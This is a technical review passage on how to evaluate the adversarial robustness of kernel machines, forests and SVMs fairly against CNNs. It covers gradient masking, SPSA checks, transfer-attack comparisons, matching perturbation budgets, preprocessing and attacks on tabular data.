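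| KMNIST | 8/255 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
| KMNIST | 20/255 | 49.5% | 69.5% | 57.6% | 30.7% |
| KMNIST | 32/255 | 13.7% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 1.0% |

On FashionMNIST, both kernel machines do much better than both CNNs. On KMNIST, the Gaussian SVM is behind LeNet at every budget shown, and the Laplacian model leads only at the larger ones. Yadav and colleagues included WideResNet to check whether a bigger CNN would close the gap, and they conclude that it wouldn't, because its accuracy falls faster than LeNet's. This holds for large budgets, but at 8/255 WideResNet is the best of these four models on KMNIST.

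The CIFAR-10 tests covered only five pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network by up to 4 points on four of the five pairs. They were about level with LeNet under L2, and LeNet did better under L∞. These results don't fit the paper's claim, in the same paragraph, that kernel machines were consistently more robust than CNNs on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a Gaussian recursive feature machine was the most robust model, though its reweighting raised the starting kernel's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% and lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. On the income data, the fully connected network was clearly more robust than the kernel machines.

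They also estimated the smallest successful L∞ perturbation for each of 388 FashionMNIST, 423 KMNIST and 479 QMNIST images by running the attack at different budgets and narrowing down where it begins to succeed. For the median KMNIST image, Gaussian kernel logistic regression needed a perturbation nearly twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did. However, these distances are all upper bounds. If the attack overestimates the kernel model's distances by a factor of two and the networks' by less, most of the advantage disappears.

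The defended kernel model raises a similar concern. When δ is small, the loss rises by at most about ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, so Yadav and colleagues penalize the gradients of the class scores during training instead of attacking each training image. On KMNIST, the model had 88.4% clean accuracy and kept 82.4% at ε = 20/255. But the penalty also shrinks the gradients PGD relies on, so it may make the model more robust, make PGD less effective at finding adversarial examples, or both.

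Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses. That argument is weak for short length scales, since a smooth loss can also be nearly flat. They also note that the datasets are simple, that the image attacks cover only Lp norms, and that they have no theoretical guarantee of the advantage.

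### What SPSA can rule out

To look for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It estimates the gradient from values of the loss alone. It draws a random vector Δ with +1 or −1 for each pixel and computes

ĝ = [L(x + aΔ) − L(x − aΔ)]/(2a) · Δ,

where a is a small step, and then averages over several draws. If the true gradient is (3, −2), then Δ = (1, 1) gives (1, 1) and Δ = (1, −1) gives (5, −5). The average is (3, −2), as it should be.

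SPSA exposed severe masking in the Laplacian random-feature models. These figures are for one such model on KMNIST, with 50,000 features.

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

With PGD alone, this model would have looked nearly as robust at 40/255 as the kernel logistic regression with 73.4%.

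Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to how the model draws its random functions. Each function is a wave, and for the Laplacian kernel the wave frequencies come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces some enormous values. A very high-frequency wave can have a huge slope but hardly affect the score. For example, the exact slope of f(x) = x + 0.0001·sin(1,000,000x) swings between −99 and 101, so its sign is close to random. SPSA with a = 0.001 compares two points 0.002 apart. The wave can change that difference by at most 0.0002, so the estimated slope is always between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the underlying slope of 1. The Gaussian kernel produces far fewer extreme frequencies, and PGD did better than SPSA on the Gaussian random-feature model that Yadav and colleagues tabulate.

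SPSA was weaker than PGD on the other kernel machines, but this does not confirm that there was no masking, contrary to what Yadav and colleagues concluded. SPSA estimates slopes of the same cross-entropy loss that PGD uses, so it tends to fail wherever that loss is flat, and it is more sensitive to flatness than PGD. In 32-bit arithmetic, two losses near 1 that differ by much less than 10⁻⁷ become the same number, and SPSA then returns exactly zero. PGD uses the exact gradient, which can be as small as 10⁻³⁸ and still have a usable sign. A model with a vanishing gradient would therefore also make SPSA weaker than PGD.

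Their SPSA was also noisy because it averaged only 16 draws, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. If all 784 pixels had slopes of the same size, 16 draws would give the right sign for only about 56% of them. Taking many steps can partly compensate, but it isn't surprising that such an attack is weaker than PGD on an ordinary model.

SPSA can prove gradient masking when it beats PGD, and it can detect ripples in the loss that make the exact gradient useless. It can't rule out a flat loss or one that slopes the wrong way over a long distance. The published SPSA figures for Gaussian kernel logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but omit KMNIST, where the model scored 73.4% and the check matters most.

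### Further checks

The simplest additional test is to raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At ε = 0.5, an L∞ attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. The model has to give that gray image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't be above 10%, and a higher measured figure proves that the attack is failing.

Yadav and colleagues tested perturbations up to 55/255, or about 0.22. At that budget, PGD reduced the Gaussian SVM's accuracy to 0.00% on FashionMNIST and 0.13% on KMNIST, so it evidently got stuck on few images there. Laplacian kernel logistic regression still had 26.0% accuracy on FashionMNIST, down from 30.6% at 40/255. This slow decline could mean that PGD makes no progress on a fixed group of images. The kernel SVMs' advantage over LeNet on FashionMNIST is therefore fairly believable, but the much larger advantage of kernel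 logistic regression needs more testing.

A margin loss, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, doesn't flatten at large scores as cross-entropy does. But it doesn't fix the kernel's own gradient. Han and Rubinstein warn that the difference f₁ − f₂ has the same flaw as f₁ alone, because both scores can fall together without their order changing. Where both scores are positive, their quotient is the better choice.

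Higher precision keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. In 64-bit arithmetic, the kernel value at distance 7 stays in the normal range down to σ ≈ 0.19. For smaller σ, a program can divide all the kernel values at x by the largest one before adding them up. This multiplies the gradient of each score by the same positive number, so the signs of its entries don't change. A study should also report how many inputs have a gradient of exactly zero. The starting kernel in the SVHN example above had a length scale of 0.05. If its distances are in ordinary pixel units, 32-bit arithmetic rounds K to zero for every training image more than 0.72 away.

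A decision-based attack doesn't use the gradient. In the example where gradient descent moved away from both training examples, this attack could start at the negative example, 7 from x, and would find the boundary at distance 5 as it moved towards x, whatever σ is. Even a simple search along the lines from x to the nearest training images of other classes quickly gives an upper bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. These attacks often miss the closest adversarial examples, as they did on tree ensembles, so they are worth running in addition to PGD but not instead of it.

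All of these checks can only lower the upper bound on a kernel machine's robust accuracy. A certificate would have to limit how fast the score can change. For one training example, the slope K·r/σ² is largest at r = σ, where it equals about 0.61/σ. For a two-class model, the smallest L2 perturbation is therefore at least

|f(x)|·σ/(0.61·Σ|αᵢ|).

With a score of 1, σ = 1 and absolute weights that add up to 1,000, this bound guarantees a distance of only 0.0016. It is loose because it assumes every training example is at the worst possible distance from x. A better bound could use the actual distances, since faraway examples have almost no influence when σ is small. A small σ, which makes kernel machines hard to attack, might then also make them easier to certify.

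## Testing every model on adversarial examples made for one of them

Linear models, forests and kernel SVMs each need their own method of attack. Many studies avoid this by attacking only the CNN. They compute adversarial examples on it with FGSM or PGD, feed the same altered images to the SVM and the forest, and compare the accuracies. SecML's *Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for a Python security library, uses this design to demonstrate transfer. It trains one surrogate model, computes adversarial examples on it, and tests them on two SVMs, a logistic regression, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the closest training examples.

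Testing every model on adversarial examples made for the CNN is an unfair way to rank them. The images are the same for all the models, but they are a white-box attack on the CNN and a transfer attack on the others. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, so the other models usually look more robust than they would if they were attacked directly.

### How the surrogate can decide the ranking

In a simple example, two linear models each take two pixels as input. Model A has weights (3, −1), model B has weights (3, 1), and the L∞ budget is 0.1. FGSM on A darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which lowers A's score by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The same change lowers B's score by only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, because B's score rises when the second pixel gets brighter. FGSM on B darkens both pixels, which lowers B's score by 0.4 and A's by 0.2.

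Suppose the test set has five "positive" images. A gives them scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, and B gives them 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50. An image stays correct if its score is larger than the drop.

| Examples made on | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| The model under test | 40% | 20% |

A study that used A as the surrogate would report that B is more robust, and a study that used B would report the opposite. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for a two-class linear model, so the last row is the robust accuracy, and A is ahead by 20 points. The study that used B would therefore rank the models correctly but report a lead three times too large.

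### Transfer between families of models

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between five kinds of model trained on MNIST: logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a CNN with four convolutional layers. They also tested an ensemble that took the majority vote of the five. For each pair, they measured the share of adversarial examples made for one model that the other misclassified.

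| Examples made on | Target | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Ensemble of five | 44.14% |
| Each of the five in turn | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Each of the five in turn | CNN | 0.82% to 38.27% |

A study that used logistic regression as its only surrogate would therefore have ranked the CNN far above the SVM and the tree, but that ranking may have had little to do with the CNN's own robustness. Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network kept only 6.4% accuracy when FGSM used the network's own gradient.

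The perturbations also differed in size. Papernot and colleagues adjusted the attacks on four models so that the perturbations had an average L1 size of 11.5%, but they couldn't adjust the attack on the tree, which produced perturbations averaging 1.05%. Examples made on the tree may have transferred badly just because their perturbations were about a tenth as large.

Adversarial examples made on one model may not fool another model of the same kind. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. At least 94% of the examples made on one logistic regression model fooled another, but between some pairs of CNNs the rate was as low as 49%. A second CNN with the same design could therefore look much more robust than the first only because the researcher made the examples on the first.

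An attacker can improve the surrogate by training it on the target's outputs. Papernot and colleagues did this with a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, which had 92.17% accuracy on clean images and turned out to be a logistic regression. After 800 queries, it misclassified 96.19% of the images altered using a logistic regression surrogate and 87.44% of those altered using a CNN surrogate, so the surrogate from the target's own family had an advantage. After 6,400 queries, the two surrogates were about equal, at 96.43% and 96.78%.

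Decision trees were much harder to copy. A CNN trained on a tree's answers agreed with it on at most 63% of the test images, and a logistic regression on at most 42%. This low agreement is a reason to distrust transfer attacks on forests, although the tree was also the easiest model to fool with adversarial examples made for other models.

Later research has narrowed the general claim. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes a 2017 study of large networks by Liu and colleagues, in which adversarial examples often transferred but rarely produced the wrong label the attacker wanted. This distinction disappears with two classes, because there is only one wrong label. The survey also describes a 2019 explanation for transfer by Ilyas and colleagues, which is that different models trained on the same data can learn the same fragile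 patterns. These patterns help predict the label, but a small change can destroy them. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments in which examples didn't always transfer and concludes that the causes of transfer are still poorly understood. Mahmood and colleagues found in 2021 that examples transferred well within a family of networks but weakly between families, such as from CNNs to vision transformers.

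### Why some surrogates transfer better

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, traced the success of a transfer attack to three quantities. Two of them follow from a short calculation. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. An attacker with an L2 budget who sees only the surrogate moves the input by ε in the direction of ĝ. If ε is small, this raises the target's loss by about

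ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along g itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖₂. The transfer attack therefore keeps a fraction cos θ of the white-box attack's effect. For models A and B above, cos θ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so an L2 attack made on one would keep 80% of its effect on the other. The L∞ attack kept only half, because it moves both pixels equally and the models disagree about the second.

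The size of g measures how sensitive the target is, which is what a comparison should be about. The angle depends on the surrogate too. A model can look robust in the shortcut either because its gradient is small or because its gradient points in a different direction from the CNN's, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two. (For a forest g is zero, so the formula says nothing about it.)

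The third quantity is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of the data. A complex model's loss may have many small peaks that come from its particular training set, and an attack that climbs one of them may fail even on another model of the same design. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models usually make better surrogates for this reason. In slides for a 2019 talk on the work, Demontis lists eight surrogates and twelve targets, including random forests, tested in every combination. The tasks were telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware.

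Transfer also depends on when the attack stops. A minimum-distance attack such as DeepFool stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so a target with a slightly different boundary may still classify the result correctly. Demontis and colleagues instead used the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong label.

The attack's stopping rule may explain why linear surrogates do well in some studies and badly in others. In *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) trained a linear SVM, an RBF-SVM and a neural network to tell 3s from 8s. Their attack changed randomly chosen pixels by small amounts, kept the changes that helped, and stopped as soon as the label flipped. The median number of attempts was 903 for the linear SVM, 1,699 for the RBF-SVM and 1,911 for the network. Examples made on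 the linear SVM had little effect on the other two models, which Izmailov and colleagues attribute to how little change the linear model needed. Examples made on Papernot and colleagues' logistic regression transferred well to the SVM and the tree, but FGSM had changed every pixel by the full budget. In a comparison, an attack that stops early would put a fragile surrogate at a double disadvantage, because the surrogate is fooled quickly and its examples are then too weak to fool the other models.

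### When FGSM hurts more than PGD

Sometimes the results show that an attack was designed against a model other than the one being tested. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested classical models that take a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) as input instead of pixels. HOG divides the image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. The "gradients" here are changes in brightness across the image, not slopes of a loss. HOG discards fine detail, so it might filter out adversarial changes.

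Hsain and colleagues used VGG16, a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, as the surrogate. They attacked it with FGSM and ten-step PGD, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They then extracted features from the altered images with eight versions of HOG and tested four classifiers on them: a linear SVM, a kernel SVM, a decision tree and nearest neighbours. FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 pairs of classifier and HOG version.

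PGD was the stronger attack on VGG16 itself, leaving about 1% accuracy compared with about 18% for FGSM. If the attacks had followed the loss of the HOG classifiers, PGD should have done at least about as well as FGSM there too. FGSM did better only when the images were transferred to a different model, so PGD's extra steps had adapted them to VGG16 in ways that didn't carry over. The target models therefore looked more robust under the attack that was stronger on VGG16.

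Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features of the surrogate that HOG discards, while FGSM disturbs the edges that HOG records. But HOG isn't necessary for the reversal, since AlexNet, another CNN, also lost more accuracy to FGSM than to PGD. It fell from about 90% to about 77% under the FGSM images and 83% under the PGD ones. The amount of change could also matter. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget, whereas PGD can reverse direction and leave many pixels closer to their original values. Changing each pixel by 4/255 in a random direction would show how much damage a change of FGSM's size does without guidance from VGG16, but the paper doesn't report this test.

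The size of the damage is harder to interpret, because Hsain and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on their training images. The table gives their results for one version of HOG at ε = 4/255. The first column comes from cross-validation, in which the classifier labels images it wasn't trained on.

| Classifier | Unseen images, clean | Training images, clean | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
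| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

Much of the kernel SVM's apparent 43-point loss under FGSM could come from changing images it had memorized, since it classified only 33.4% of unseen images correctly before any attack. The same is true of nearest neighbours and the tree. The linear SVM had memorized very little, so its drop of nearly 15 points is better evidence of transfer. At 8/255, all four classifiers fell to between 13% and 18%, well below their accuracy on unseen images, so the transferred examples clearly reduced their accuracy at that budget.

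The choice of features affected the results about as much as the choice of classifier. At 4/255, the kernel SVM's accuracy under FGSM ranged from 28.4% to 59.8% depending on the version of HOG, and was highest when HOG normalized contrast over larger blocks.

### A forest that lost to the weaker attack

Testing every model on adversarial examples made for one of them doesn't always favor the others. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared a random forest with two neural networks on 1.2 million network traffic records in 12 classes, one of them benign. One network was an LSTM, which is designed for sequences. They call the other a CNN, but it has six fully connected layers and no sliding filters, so the study provides no evidence about CNNs. They attacked each network using its own gradient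 and tested the forest on the examples made for the "CNN". They measured the attack budget in standard deviations of each feature.

| ε | Attack | "CNN" | LSTM | Forest (transferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | FGSM | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 0.01 | PGD | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 0.05 | FGSM | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| 0.05 | PGD | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
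| 0.1 | FGSM | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 0.1 | PGD | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest's accuracy fell 73 points to 26.8% at the smallest budget (ε = 0.01), and Raj and colleagues recommend CNNs for intrusion detection. Attacking the forest directly, instead of with transferred examples, could only have lowered its accuracy further. The ranking at this budget still depends on the networks' robust accuracy, for which PGD gives only upper bounds. It holds if the fully connected network's true robust accuracy is above 26.8%, that is, if PGD's figure of 85.4% is less than about 59 points too high. That is plausible for an undefended network after 40 steps. At ε = 0.1, the upper bounds for the three models are within about three points of each other, so the study can't rank them there.

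The study also includes a "CLEVER" score, named after a method for estimating the smallest perturbation. The paper defines the score as the average distance between samples of the same class. It doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can't confirm the ranking.

The reason the forest failed is less clear. Its accuracy hardly changed between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and benign traffic makes up 26.9% of the test set. A forest that labelled everything benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.114. The forest's F1 score was between 0.112 and 0.118 in five of the six tests, so it may have labelled almost every record benign. Raj and colleagues write that the forest's detection of benign traffic essentially failed, which doesn't fit this explanation unless they mean the false negatives that such labelling would cause. A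 confusion matrix, which counts the predicted labels for each true class, would show whether the forest labelled the records this way.

Raj and colleagues blame the forest's thresholds, which a tiny change can cross. But every forest has thresholds, and the one in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* held up on other traffic data under an exact attack, though with limits on which features the attacker could change. The choice of features may matter more. Their listed features include the flow ID (a label for each connection), the port numbers and the timestamp. They converted the IDs to integers and the timestamps to seconds since 1970. If the people who recorded the data ran each type of attack at a set time, a forest could identify the attacks from the timestamps and get nearly perfect accuracy on clean data without learning much about the traffic.

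A forest that relies on record IDs and timestamps could be very fragile. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 would move a record by about 14 minutes, which could put it outside the period of its attack. If each of the 1.2 million records had its own ID, the same budget would shift the ID by about 3,500 places. A real attacker can choose when to attack but can't edit an ID that the researchers assigned. Retraining all three models without the IDs, ports and timestamps would show how much these features contribute.

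A data processing mistake could also produce a sudden drop followed by a flat line, for instance if the forest was trained on unscaled features but tested on scaled ones. Running the attack code with ε = 0 would check for this.

Testing with random noise would help distinguish between these explanations. Raj and colleagues describe a test with Gaussian noise at standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but they don't report the forest's accuracy on the noisy data. They only mark the forest as not recommended when the data shift and state that the "CNN" copes best. It is therefore unknown whether the forest failed because the changes were adversarial or would have failed under any change of this size.

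### Direct attacks, transferred examples and random noise

A fair test attacks each model directly, with a method that suits it, and also tries the adversarial examples made for every other model, so that no model faces a much smaller search for errors than the others. As in AutoAttack, an input counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack. All altered versions must stay within the same perturbation budget.

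Suppose a kernel SVM classifies 70 of 100 images correctly under PGD and 65 under adversarial examples made on a CNN, with 50 correct under both. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%. PGD missed adversarial examples within the budget for the 20 images that survived it but not the transferred examples, which is a sign of gradient masking. An attacker with full access could also use the transferred examples, so a direct attack that does worse than them is incomplete.

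If the direct attack is exact, as it can be for a linear model or a small forest, the transferred examples can't lower the accuracy further. They are still a quick way to check the code. If the model misclassifies a transferred example made from an input that the exact method found to be safe, either the code has a bug or the two attacks had different budgets.

When an exact attack on a forest takes too long, a surrogate made for that forest should be a better source of adversarial examples than an unrelated CNN. Cohen and Giryes (2021), in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, built one to attack a defence in which a forest takes as input a network's scores for many randomly altered copies of an image. One group of their attacks targets the network and ignores the forest. For the strongest group, they trained a six-layer network to imitate the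 forest and attached it to the first network, so that the attack could follow a gradient through both. They reported the two groups separately, so readers can see what the attacker knew in each. The imitation may still be poor, as it was for the decision tree of Papernot and colleagues, so a study should also report how often the surrogate and the forest agree.

The noise baseline shows how much of the damage comes from the direction of the change. On a linear model with n weights of typical size m, random signs make most of the changes cancel, so noise typically shifts the score by ε·m·√n, while FGSM shifts it by ε·m·n. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, these shifts are 0.28 and 7.84. With the intrusion study's 30 features, noise has about 18% of the attack's effect, compared with under 4% for the images, so the baseline is especially important for tabular data.

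If noise lowers a model's accuracy nearly as much as transferred examples do, the model is sensitive to almost any change, and we learn little from the comparison about how well the examples transfer. A noisy input that the model misclassifies still counts against its robust accuracy, since the attacker could have chosen it. The noise baseline should be the average accuracy over several draws of the noise.

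The random noise has to match the attack's budget. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.01. With 30 features, at least one changes by more than 0.02 in about three out of four draws. Randomly adding exactly ε to each feature or subtracting it changes every feature as much as FGSM does and stays within the budget.

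## Making the perturbation budget equivalent across models

A budget of ε = 0.1 describes the same attack on two models only if it limits changes to the same raw input, in the same norm and the same units. Many programs rescale, threshold or summarize the input before passing it to the classifier, and these steps often differ between kinds of model. If a study applies ε after steps that differ, the same budget allows different changes to the raw input for each model.

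### Converting ε between units

Suppose a CNN takes pixels between 0 and 1, while an SVM takes standardized pixels, z = (x − μ)/s, where μ and s are the pixel's mean and standard deviation over the training set. A change of δ in x changes z by δ/s. The table converts a budget of 0.1 from each scale to the other for three pixels with different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation s | 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, in standardized units | 0.1 in standardized units, on the 0–1 scale |
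|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.002 |

No single ε for the SVM matches the CNN's budget, because the conversion to standardized units differs from pixel to pixel. If the SVM is linear and gives each of the three raw pixels a weight of 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale can lower its score by 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 in standardized units can lower it by only 0.052. An image with a score of 0.2 can therefore be misclassified under the first budget but not the second.

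The simplest solution is to treat standardization as the model's first layer. The attack then changes x, and its gradient passes through the division by s. Hsain and colleagues did this for their CNNs, where a budget of 4/255 in the image becomes about 0.07 in standardized units. But they first enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels and applied the budget to the enlarged images. Their attacker can therefore change four times as many pixels, so a budget of 4/255 allows an attack at least as strong as it would on the original images.

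A perturbation budget measured in standard deviations, like the one in Raj and colleagues' intrusion-detection study, is fair if every model gets the same one. But a few extreme values in the training data can inflate the standard deviation and allow much larger perturbations.

### Thresholding on MNIST

Preprocessing can also undo an attack. Suppose the preprocessing step sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.02 to 0.32 or lower one from 0.95 to 0.65, but the classifier still receives 0 and 1. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold, and most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

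Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyzed this effect on artificial data. One class has a pattern of +1s and −1s, the other has the opposite pattern, and each feature of an example matches its class with probability ½ + τ. Take 10,000 features and τ = 0.125, so that a feature matches 62.5% of the time. A linear classifier can count matches minus mismatches, which gives about 2,500 for the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 100. It makes almost no errors on unaltered examples. But an attacker who moves every feature by 0.375 lowers the score by 3,750 and flips nearly all of them. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can have an error rate below one sixth at budgets above 3τ, which is 0.375 here. With a threshold at zero in front of it, the same classifier keeps its accuracy at every ε below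 1, because no feature changes sign. (These features run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual pixel scale.)

They then tried a similar idea on real images, replacing a CNN's first layer with a fixed one that outputs how far each pixel exceeds ε and how far it exceeds 1 − ε. On MNIST, this came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1, with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels aren't close to black or white, it made no significant difference.

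In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared an ordinary CNN, a CNN with thresholded inputs, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CNN, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran many attacks and kept the most successful one for each image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
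| CNN | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| CNN with thresholded inputs | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| CNN with adversarial training | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |

Thresholding raised the CNN's accuracy from 0% to 64% under L∞ attacks but didn't help under L2 attacks, because an L2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Raising n black pixels to 0.5 is a change of L2 size 0.5√n, so a budget of 1.5 is enough to raise nine. The threshold then turns those nine pixels fully white, and the classifier receives a change of L2 size 3, twice the budget.

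An L0 attacker can turn a black pixel white directly, and no threshold prevents this. The thresholded CNN still did better under L0, but the median number of pixels the attacks needed rose only from 9 to 11.

Even the L∞ gain isn't entirely desirable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of MNIST images that people label differently but that become identical after thresholding. The model has to give both the same label, so it is insensitive to a change that should affect its prediction.

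Thresholding could help other kinds of model too. The adversarial examples that Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh found for their MNIST forest had an average L∞ distance of only 0.009 from the original images. A forest's output on thresholded images can't change until some pixel crosses 0.5, so the attacker would need a far larger change on a mostly black and white image. A study that thresholds the forest's inputs but not the CNN's would wrongly attribute the threshold's effect to the forest. Studies should therefore make the same preprocessing available to every model and, ideally, test each one with and without it.

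The attack also has to start from the original image and pass through the preprocessing. An ordinary gradient attack fails on a threshold, as it does on a forest. Schott and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when computing the model's output but ignores it when computing the gradient. To shrink the perturbation after a successful attack without changing the label, they reset every pixel that hadn't crossed the threshold to its original value and moved the others back to 0.5. They needed several attacks to lower the thresholded CNN's accuracy to 64%. The best single attack left it at 67%, and transferred examples alone left it at 85%.

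### Perturbing the features or the image

Classical models often take extracted features instead of pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums, where the weights for each sum form a vector u of length 1. An L∞ change of ε to the image can shift that sum by up to ε·Σ|uᵢ|. If u has 784 equal entries of 1/28, then Σ|uᵢ| = 28, so an image budget of 0.1 can move the feature by 2.8. With ε = 0.1 set on the feature itself, the attacker can move it only 1/28 as far.

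With L2, the image and feature budgets agree much better. PCA directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so an image change of size ε never moves the feature vector by more than ε. Any feature change of size ε also corresponds to an image change of size ε, as long as the pixels stay between 0 and 1 and the program doesn't rescale the features afterwards.

HOG features have no such conversion, and some combinations of values may not correspond to any image. An attacker who edits the feature vector directly could therefore create an input that no image would produce.

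Attacking the feature vector is a reasonable way to compare classifiers that use the same features, such as a forest and an SVM on the same HOG vectors. It can't show that HOG with an SVM is more robust than a CNN on pixels. Testing that claim requires changing the image and extracting the features again, as Hsain and colleagues did in their transfer tests.

A successful attack on the features doesn't prove that the complete system is vulnerable until somebody finds an image that produces the altered features. An exact method can prove that a prediction is safe against any change to the image within the budget if it finds no other label in a region of feature space known to contain the features of every such image.

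### Why the ranking depends on the norm

Two linear models can swap places when the norm changes. Suppose model A gives each of 100 pixels a weight of 0.1, model B gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, and both have a score of 1 on the same image. The distance formula for linear models gives these smallest perturbations, ignoring the limits on pixel values:

| Norm | Model A | Model B |
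|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 10 | 1 |

Model A is ten times easier to fool than model B under L∞ and ten times harder under L1. An L∞ attack on a decision forest is easier when the split thresholds are close to the input's values, while an L0 attack is easier when altering a few features can change the forest's vote.

In Schott and colleagues' results above, a different model ranks first under each norm. The adversarially trained CNN ranks first under L∞ and last under L0. The nearest-neighbour classifier ranks first under L2, but this lead is less certain because several of the gradient attacks couldn't run on that classifier. Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted trees, which were hardened under L0, also became weaker under the other norms.

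A study therefore needs results in several norms, with strong attacks for each norm. Under L2, the decision-based Boundary Attack reduced the adversarially trained CNN's accuracy to 37%, while no other single attack reduced it below 71%. Without the Boundary Attack, that CNN would have ranked first under L2 as well.

### Valid attacks on tabular data

Forests are mostly used on tabular data, where a small change in some norm may be impossible or meaningless. A field such as marital status has no value halfway between "single" and "married". Networks often receive it as one-hot features, with a separate 0 or 1 for each category, so changing the category changes two features by 1 each. That change has an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 1.41. A forest may instead receive a code from 0 to 10, and the same change might move the code by a tenth of its range. If ε is 0.1 of each encoded feature's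 range, the attacker could then change the category for the forest but not for the network. The study should define the budget on the original field and then encode the perturbed value for each model.

Some fields are outside the attacker's control, and some depend on one another. For example, a web address can't be shorter than its hostname. If a lender calculates a ratio from an applicant's debt and income, the attacker can change the ratio only by changing one of them. Defining the attack on the original fields also works when one model uses calculated features and another doesn't.

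*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on neural networks that is designed to respect such limits. The attack scales the budget by each numerical field's range R, so a field can move by at most εR. The paper sets ε to 1/30, so if web addresses in the data vary in length by 300 characters, the attacker can add or remove up to ten. Changing a category doesn't count towards this limit. To keep the number of changed fields low, the attack runs repeatedly, each time freezing the field that contributes least.

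*CaFA* finds rules relating the fields by searching the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur. After the gradient attack, a solver adjusts some of the fields until the record satisfies these rules. The attack counts as a success only if the model still misclassifies the adjusted record.

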